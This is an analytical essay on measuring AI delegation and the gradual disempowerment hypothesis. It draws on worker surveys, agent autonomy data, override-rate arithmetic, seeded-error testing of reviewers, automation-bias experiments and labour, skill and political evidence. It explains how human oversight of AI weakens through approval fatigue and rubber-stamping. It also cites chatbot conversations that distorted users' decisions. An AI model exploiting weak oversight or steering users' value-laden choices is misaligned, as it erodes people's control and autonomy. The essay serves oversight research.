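Employees can report whether software directs their work, even when their employer wouldn't describe it as making decisions. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which 19% of employees in the EU said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. Clerical workers, technicians and machine operators reported this more often than managers and professionals.

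Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) reports shares of employees, so it does not measure shares of decisions either. An employee counts if a program does the task "to either a large extent or some extent". A nurse whose roster comes entirely from software therefore counts the same as one whose manager uses it to fill occasional gaps. A nurse may also not know whether the manager checks the roster before it goes out.

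The survey is in its eighth edition and goes back more than three decades, with over 36,600 face-to-face interviews in the latest round. The question asks about computer programs rather than AI, which helps in a long series because a change in what people call AI, like the one that disrupted the American business survey, would matter less. But a program that follows a manager's fixed rules counts as much as one that makes its own assessment, so the figures can't separate new delegation to AI from the use of ordinary office software.

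The European Commission (2025) published results from a larger survey of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states, in which 24% had their schedules set automatically, compared with 10% in Eurofound's survey. Differences in samples and questions could contribute to the gap, as could growth in automatic scheduling.

Commercial surveys have begun to ask about AI that acts by itself. In EY's *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans* (2026), 16% of more than 18,000 respondents had used systems that act on their behalf without human intervention, for example to buy things or do routine banking. This is still an adoption rate, so it doesn't measure how much they delegated.

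PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its data limited agents to looking things up. The figures come from a trade publication and are weak evidence about companies in general, but it is useful to ask what companies allow agents to do. An agent that can't make a payment can't decide to make one, and a company can check that permission in its computer system instead of relying on an executive's impression.

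### How people supervise agents

AI companies can observe whether people use such permissions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API and sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026.

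Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual growth of trust, but notes that some people may just be changing a default they dislike. People who reach 750 sessions were probably also keener on the tool from the start.

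Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic argues that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, so more automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean less oversight.

This is plausible, but interruptions per turn are a poor measure of how closely people watch, because turns can differ in length. If a beginner's turns last one minute and an expert's last three, a beginner who interrupts 5% of turns does so three times per hour of the agent's work, while an expert who interrupts 9% does so 1.8 times. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much,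 and 7% because people had enough help to continue alone.

The agent worked unattended for about 45 seconds in the median turn, and this hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that people were changing how they used the agent as well as getting a more capable one.

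However, time is an unreliable measure of how much users delegate, because AI gets faster. Anthropic has a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. In that mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes, even though the user had delegated the same work. Estimating how long a person would need for the work would avoid this problem, but it would bring back the uncertainty of relying on a model's estimates.

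The API data include agents outside programming. Anthropic had Claude judge each tool call, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is tedious. When Anthropic checked these labels, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures could be lower. They could also be higher, because a customer may have someone review the result later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

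Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic reports the share of irreversible actions and the share with human involvement separately. The share of actions that were both irreversible and taken without human involvement would be more useful, because an agent that sends a refusal by itself may have taken a decision away from a person, while one that edits a draft by itself has taken away little. This combined figure would still give too much weight to long jobs made up of many small actions, and software engineering already accounts for nearly half of the calls.

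### Personal decisions in chat

People also ask chatbots to make decisions that depend on their personal values. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment, rates 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate or their judgments and actions don't fit their own values.

A conversation rarely shows what the user does afterwards, so the study mainly measures potential, meaning whether the conversation could lead to one of these results. The type closest to delegation is "action distortion potential", in which a user leaves a value-laden decision or action to the AI. For example, some users asked the AI what to write to a romantic partner over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send its replies almost word for word. The study also found users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages and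 made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates are higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. A rate per conversation understates how many people are affected, because people have many conversations. If the rate were one in 2,000 and cases occurred at random, someone with 500 conversations a year would have a 22% chance of at least one. But cases surely cluster among people who are vulnerable or who ask about these topics very often, so the chance for most people must be much smaller.

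In the rated conversations that the study uses for its trends, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the disempowerment potential was moderate or severe. A company that tracked only satisfaction could therefore see its scores improve as the problem got worse.

This study doesn't quite measure who decides, because under its definition neither deferring to an AI nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Someone who lets Claude choose their job, their flat and their holidays counts as fully empowered if they understand the situation and the choices fit their values, even if they could no longer choose without it. This definition is reasonable for judging whether a conversation harms someone. But the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is also about what happens if the AI's choices later stop fitting people's values, and in that case it matters a great deal whether people can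 still choose for themselves.

### Government registers

Most of these sources leave out decisions by governments. Several governments publish registers of the algorithms or AI systems they use, including the Dutch Algorithm Register, Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the US federal inventory of AI uses. The British form covers how a system fits into a decision, how often officials use it, what people review and how someone can appeal. For uses that could affect people's rights or safety, the 2024 US inventory included a question on whether the system could take a significant decision or action without direct human involvement.

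These are the right questions, but the answers describe official procedure. If the imaginary lender were a ministry, it would report in its entry for year three that an officer reviews every recommendation. That would be accurate whether the officer spent twenty minutes or twenty seconds on each application.

Counting the entries in government AI inventories doesn't help much in measuring how far decisions are delegated to AI. The American inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, but a tool that summarizes meetings and a system that sorts millions of benefit claims each count as one entry. The number also rises when a department registers software it has had for years. Some of the most heavily automated decisions, such as fines from speed cameras, may not appear if officials don't think of the software as AI.

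The law can also determine in advance who is recorded as making a decision. Canada's directive on automated decision-making allows software to decide alone when the likely impact is low or moderate, but requires a person to make the final decision when it is high or very high. The rule is sensible, but while it is in force, a register will list people as making the most important decisions, however little they contribute.

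A register could be used to track delegation over time if each entry included annual counts of how many decisions the system was involved in, how many took effect without anyone looking at them, how many a reviewer changed, and how many were reversed on appeal. Departments probably hold most of these numbers already. Reversals on appeal are especially valuable because they don't depend on the reviewer admitting a mistake, although they miss everyone who didn't know they could appeal or gave up.

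Private employers have no equivalent. Aloisi and De Stefano want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review and to require employers to tell workers which systems they use and what criteria shape the decisions. If employers also had to report how often human review changed a decision, the Act would also produce data on delegation.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

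The override rate is the share of AI recommendations or actions that the responsible person rejects or changes. Any system that records approvals can produce it, so it is an obvious candidate for tracking whether people still make the decisions. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests, which leaves an override rate of 7%.

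We can't tell from the override rate alone whether people approve 93% of requests because 93% are fine or because they have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Suppose that two loan officers each review 1,000 recommendations and override 20, or 2%. They use different software.

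| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Recommendations overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught, at most | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Errors that get through, at least | 0 | 80 |

Officer A may be a perfect reviewer. Officer B lets through at least 80 bad decisions, with an identical override rate. What one would want to know is

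share of errors caught = wrong recommendations overridden / all wrong recommendations

These figures are the best case for both officers, because they assume that neither ever overrides a correct recommendation. If e is the software's error rate, d the share of errors that the officer catches and g the share of correct recommendations that the officer wrongly overrides, then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × g

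and therefore

d = (override rate − (1 − e) × g) / e

If both officers wrongly override 1% of correct recommendations, A catches 51% of errors and B catches 11%.

Changes in the override rate are as hard to interpret as its level. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People probably intervened less because there was less to correct. But suppose the lender's software improves from 10% errors to 2%, and its officers go from catching 60% of errors to catching 20% because they now rarely find any. If they never override a correct decision, the override rate falls from 6% to 0.4%. If they had stayed as careful as before, it would have fallen only to 1.2%. Someone who saw only the override rate couldn't tell how much of the fall came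 from carelessness.

Calculating d requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and organizations often never find out. If the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no repayment to observe. Blind second opinions on a random sample would help, but two officers can reasonably disagree about the same application. Another option is to use cases where the right answer is known in advance.

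### Do people catch wrong advice?

Experiments on who makes the decisions are mostly about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the ten practice images but wrong for 12 of the 40 images that followed.

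| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to the results when the advice was good. An organization whose software was usually right could replace its experts with beginners and see no change in quality until the software failed. The lender could make this mistake with its loan officers.

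People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw unaltered recommendations. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

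Other evidence suggests that people may defer no more to software than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When other information contradicted a prediction, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. The last experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made the civil servants warier of algorithms, but the earlier experiments, with other participants, had the same result.

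If so, "automation bias" is partly a new name for the ordinary habit of trusting advisers. Trusting AI could still have larger consequences, because one model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of officials at once, far more people than a bad human adviser usually reaches.

None of these experiments measures how often people catch wrong suggestions in real workplaces. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main mammography set and half of the cases for one group of doctors, far more than a lender would tolerate. People in an experiment also know they are being studied. Both conditions should make them more suspicious than usual, so everyday catch rates may well be lower. But a radiologist who might miss a real patient's cancer has a stronger reason to look carefully.

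### Seeded errors

A seeded-error test is a workplace experiment that puts known mistakes into a reviewer's normal queue. It resembles the LessWrong proposal for catching overseers who sign everything. Airports have used a similar method, called threat image projection, for more than two decades. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine displays a message that the threat was artificial if the screener flags the bag, and otherwise records a miss and notifies the screener.

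Airports need this because real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one. If nobody at an airport has found a bomb all year, that doesn't show whether its screeners are good or bad. If AI software keeps improving, its errors will also become rarer, and it will be increasingly hard to judge the people who review its work by how many errors they find.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Seeded errors can therefore keep reviewers alert as well as test them, but an occasional test may overstate the share of errors they normally catch. If the lender adds 50 wrong recommendations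 to 1,000 real ones that include 20 errors, the error rate rises from 2% to nearly 7%, and its officers may catch a larger share than they would in a normal month. Seeding fewer errors at a time, but all year round, would avoid most of this distortion.

If the officers catch 40 of the 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A year of such tests would give a fairly precise figure for the whole office, though not for each officer.

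The lender could also include recommendations that it knows are correct, to measure how often officers wrongly override them. It could then estimate the software's real error rate from the overrides:

e = (override rate − g) / (d − g)

This is the same correction that researchers use to estimate the share of AI-written code from an imperfect detector. It lets a lender that knows how accurately its officers review recommendations estimate the software's error rate from their override rate, which is almost uninformative on its own. If officers override 3% of real recommendations, catch 60% of seeded errors and wrongly override 1% of correct recommendations, the software's error rate is (3 − 1) / (60 − 1) = 3.4%. The officers then miss about 14 errors in every 1,000 recommendations.

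All of this assumes that the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A refusal for an applicant with a high income and no debts is much easier to invent and catch than one based on a subtle misreading of a bank statement. Real errors are likely to become more like the misread statement as AI improves. The lender could use actual mistakes that came to light later, through complaints or audits, as seeds, but this would still leave out the mistakes that nobody discovered.

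The lender must also make sure that a seeded refusal never reaches a real applicant, which is easy with an airport scanner but harder with a system that sends letters automatically. Officers may learn to recognize the fake applications, or resent being tested. A manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate has an incentive to choose easy seeds, so someone outside the office should choose them.

Testers would need to keep some seeded mistakes the same over decades to tell whether reviewers were getting better or worse at catching them. A second, changing set would show how well reviewers coped with the mistakes that current software makes. The fixed set would eventually become outdated, since a reviewer in 2045 may never see the kind of error that AI made in 2026, but testers could link old and new sets by running them side by side for a while.

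A catch rate also covers only decisions that someone reviews. In year four, the lender's officers might catch 80% of the errors among the 300 loans they still handle, while nobody checks the 700 that the software decides alone. If the software is wrong equally often in both groups, people catch 24% of all its errors (80% of 30%). Reporting only the 80% would make human oversight look as strong as it was before the lender handed most of its decisions to the software.

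## Whether more delegation goes with less human influence

Even a perfect count of the decisions that software makes would be a poor warning signal unless increases in the count went with changes in things people care about. Carbon dioxide is a useful indicator because of its known link to warming. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, people should eventually lose jobs, pay, skills, and political influence as delegation increases.

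### What firms report about headcount

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months.

| Effect of AI on employment | Dec 2023–Feb 2024 | Nov 2025–Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decrease | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok sees this as unusually direct evidence that AI has hardly affected employment so far. But the first round's percentages are shares of the firms that use AI (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of AI on the workforce*), and many more firms use AI now. If the second round has the same denominator, the share of all firms with AI-related employment decreases rose from 0.13% (2.6% of about 5%) to 0.36% (2.0% of about 18%), although the share among AI users fell. Some of the rise comes from the wider question about AI use, which also counts firms that only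 use AI to draft letters and have little reason to change their staffing.

A larger share of firms expected AI to change their employment than later reported that it had. In the first round, 6.5% of firms using AI expected it to increase their employment within six months, and 6.1% expected it to reduce employment. Two years later, the shares reporting an actual increase or decrease were each still below 3%.

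The averages also combine light and heavy users of AI, whose results differ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms which use AI in more business functions and invest more in it are more likely to report employment decreases. Once these factors are controlled for, workers' use of AI in their own tasks has no significant link with decreases. This fits the idea that handing work over to AI matters more than simply using it, but it is only a correlation. A firm that had already decided to cut costs might both buy AI and shed staff. Heavy replacement of tasks also became more common. Among firms where AI had taken over some of their workers' tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over a moderate or large number rose from 15% to 29% between the two rounds.

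### The missing white-collar jobs

Employment statistics look much worse than the firms' answers. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, this is mostly because employers haven't hired workers, rather than because they have laid them off.

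That is one way for firms to report no change while hiring falls. Suppose the imaginary lender has 20 staff, loses three a year and would normally hire four. With AI it hires three. Its manager may well answer that AI has had no effect on employment, because the lender still has 20 staff, although hiring is down by a quarter and there would have been 21 staff without AI. Strictly, the right answer is "decrease", because the question asks about AI's effect. But to give that answer, the manager has to imagine how many people the lender would have hired without AI, which is much harder than remembering last year's headcount.

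Managers' answers would leave out some missing jobs even if they were all accurate. A start-up that uses AI from its first day may never need the staff that an older rival once hired. A translation agency that loses its customers to chatbots may lay people off without using AI itself.

A small percentage of firms can also account for many jobs. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, so 0.36% of them is about 22,000. If the 1.5 million missing jobs were spread evenly over four years, that would be about 190,000 per half-year, or nine for each of those firms. A few large employers could account for much of that. So the survey and the report don't contradict each other, but neither shows how many of the missing jobs are due to AI.

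The figure of 1.5 million depends heavily on the choice of trend. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, gets twice as many missing jobs in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by assuming that employment in finance, information, and professional and business services kept growing at its 2015–19 rate of 1.9% a year. For a sector that starts with 32 million jobs, assuming growth of 1.2% instead of 1.9% would lower the number of missing jobs after six years by about 1.45 million.

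Levanon argues that a correction after the technology industry's hiring spree can't explain the gap, since the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of it. Levanon adds that a temporary shock should fade, whereas this gap is still widening. These are good points, but the timing counts against AI as the main cause. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Ten months later, only 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services. Something else must have caused most of the early shortfall, and it may not have gone away. The report mentions higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring.

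### Young workers and heavy spenders

More detailed studies compare occupations or firms that differ in their exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for other changes at each firm. A relative fall of 16% could mean, for example, that employment grew by 5% in the less exposed jobs and fell by 12% in the exposed ones. Experienced workers' employment was stable.

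The changes occurred mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it. This is probably the best evidence so far that delegation, as opposed to use, goes with lower demand for people. But the evidence has the same weaknesses as the automation labels it relies on, and employers may have had other reasons to stop hiring junior programmers.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Unemployment can stay flat even if fewer graduates become programmers, because a graduate who works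 in a café instead is still employed.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's payment records to workforce data for 21,559 American firms. Firms in the top third for AI spending per employee increased their headcount by about 10% over the two years after adoption, compared with similar firms that adopted later, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent less had no detectable change.

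This doesn't show that AI creates jobs overall. A firm that expects to grow may buy AI for that reason, and adopters were already growing faster than other firms. Some of their growth could also come from taking customers from rivals. If a lender with AI wins a competitor's customers and hires two people to serve them, and the competitor then lays off ten, total employment falls by eight even though the lender has grown.

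Researchers disagree about whether AI affects jobs or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mostly through employment rather than pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, instead found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. About 90% of the executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on their headcount over three years, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

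### Labour's share of income

If the economy came to need people much less, the share of income that goes to workers should fall. Researchers can calculate this share without defining or detecting AI, and the data go back a long way. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and they expect the share to drift towards zero if AI replaces most human labour.

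The labour share is pay per hour divided by output per hour. If output per hour rises by 3% and pay by 1%, a share of 60% falls to 58.8%.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics initially put the labor share at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The figure covers only businesses outside farming, which is one reason it is below 60%. Most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT existed, so the record low is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than its timing during an AI boom suggests.

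Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found that about a third of the earlier decline came from the way statisticians divide self-employed people's income between labour and capital. They thought moving labour-intensive production abroad was a leading explanation for the rest. Pay also depends on the balance of power between employers and workers. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argues that slow wage growth came from policy decisions that favoured employers and had little to do with technology. If chip makers earn huge profits from selling AI hardware, the labour share falls before anyone has delegated anything to AI.

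A fall to 40% would be hard to explain without an enormous change in how the economy works, but a fall of one or two points, which is all one could expect in the next few years, has too many possible causes.

### Do people lose skills they delegate?

People can take work back from AI only if they can still do it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out these growths on the screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether doctors used the AI. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

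| | Patients | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before, no AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

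The last row is a reason for caution, because these doctors found fewer adenomas with the software than they had without it a few months earlier, whereas trials have generally found that such software helps doctors find more. The doctors may have become worse at searching in general. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time for each patient, since the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's alerts, a habit they might drop within weeks, and the study didn't follow them for long enough to tell.

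Experiments on learning have a stronger design. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that both groups took without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. These students failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had, but over a generation either would leave fewer people with the skill.

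Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation taken away. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. This is worrying for delegated decisions, which rely on this kind of thinking. But the study had only 16 pilots and no measurements from earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

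### Why skill behaves like a stock

Delegation is a flow, which can stop from one month to the next. Skill is a stock, like water in a reservoir:

skilled people next year = skilled people now + newly trained − those who leave or lose the skill

Suppose the lender has ten officers who can assess an application by hand, loses a tenth of them each year and trains no replacements. Fewer than five remain after seven years, and about one after twenty. The AI's share of decisions could stay at 70% throughout. That share alone would not show that the lender, which could have taken the decisions back within days at the start, no longer has the people to do so.

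The fewer officers a lender has left, the longer it takes to recover. If each remaining officer can train one newcomer every two years, and nobody else leaves, going from five officers back to ten takes two years, while going from one to ten takes between six and eight. A lender with none would have to find a teacher elsewhere, which is difficult if no other lender has any either.

Training for a job can decline before AI is good enough to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace. In *The Expertise Upheaval* (2025), Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues warn that AI is removing some of the entry-level work through which people used to become experts. There are faint signs of this in hiring. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average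 in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The skills that matter for human influence are the ones people need to notice that an AI system is wrong, overrule it and do without it for a while. People have given up many other skills, such as doing long division at work, without regretting it. Moon and Boudreaux of RAND recommend testing whether an organization could go back to human decisions. Such a test would directly measure how much of the skills that matter people still have.

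### Governments that don't need taxpayers

No study has shown that delegation to AI has reduced people's political influence. The main evidence is indirect and comes from oil states, which Kulveit and colleagues liken to governments that would depend on taxes on AI profits.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. But a country may depend on oil because bad government has ruined the rest of its economy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that becoming more reliant on resources did not generally make a country less democratic.

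Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. On this account, oil does political damage once the state collects the money. This seems a plausible way to reconcile the results, though choosing a turning point after seeing the data makes it easier to find a pattern.

If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI. An oil state usually owns its oil, but private companies own most AI, so a government has to tax them to get a share of the profits. The result might be a state that depends on a few companies, which is a different problem from a state that depends on nobody. The United States is far from either, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, although the income taxes include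 taxes on investment income.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. That is encouraging for countries where voters could still write the rules before AI profits become important. But the comparison with oil may be too optimistic, because even the richest oil state needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders or stop working. A ruler who could replace them with AI would need people less than any ruler in these data sets did.

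### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026 the philosopher Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the hypothesis leaves out resistance. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline, and that they treat people as onlookers to the disaster. In the past people have fought back, from the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. The people who stand to lose work now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

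Jedlička also doubts that the same process would happen everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Fear of advanced AI might cause an upheaval before the technology arrives and so redirect it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing the laws and opinions that might have stopped them.

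I think the best reply goes further and uses the hypothesis itself.

A strike works because employers need the strikers. The studios had to negotiate in 2023 because they couldn't make new shows without writers. If AI could write the shows, the same strike would do the studios little harm. Successful resistance today is therefore evidence that people have influence now, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but not that they will keep it. Jedlička also concedes that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

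The critique is stronger against the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Some countries would probably restrict delegation early, while their citizens still had the power to insist on it. Those countries might fall behind their competitors, but competition hasn't forced all rich countries to adopt the same labour laws or welfare systems.

Resistance to delegation could also change how delegation relates to human influence, so researchers would have to keep estimating the link. For example, if a measured rise in delegation alarmed voters, and parliament responded by giving everyone the right to have a person reconsider an AI decision, delegation could keep rising while people regained influence. Carbon dioxide measurements don't have this problem, because a given amount of the gas traps the same heat however people react to the data.

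### What data would show a link

The waiting times in this table are rough guesses.

| Outcome | Comparison | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Payroll records of firms before and after they hand over particular tasks | 1–3 |
| Skill | Staff randomly assigned to work with or without AI, all tested without it every year | 2–5 |
| Control of an institution | Public offices that get AI in random order, with records of appeals and of how fast a new rule takes effect | 3–5 |
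| Political influence | Countries that delegate more and less, with records of what voters wanted and what governments did | 20 or more |

The data on jobs are the closest to ready. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) surveys what American agencies already collect. The Census Bureau could link firms' answers about AI to their later payroll records, which would show whether firms that reported no effect later hired fewer people than similar firms. The Bureau would need to ask which tasks firms had handed over to AI, not just whether they use it.

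Studies of skill mainly need more people and more time. A study needs roughly 800 patients in each group, about what the Polish study had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, it needs about 3,500 in each. Researchers should also randomize doctors rather than days, so that some doctors never use the AI and can be compared with those who do.

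Political influence will take much longer to measure. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 to estimate whose preferences American policy followed. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once they accounted for the preferences of organized interest groups and the rich. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans want the same thing on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. Since two decades of data haven't settled how much influence voters had before AI, a few years of data won't show how AI has changed it.

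All of these studies would also measure the link only at the levels of delegation that exist while they run. Under the hypothesis, harm may stay small as long as institutions still need people for something important, then become large once they don't. If so, researchers who found no effect where AI makes 10% of the decisions would learn very little about the effect at 90%. They could partly address this by starting with the few activities that organizations have already handed over almost completely, such as approving small loans, and checking whether the people affected can still get a decision explained, reversed or made by someone else.
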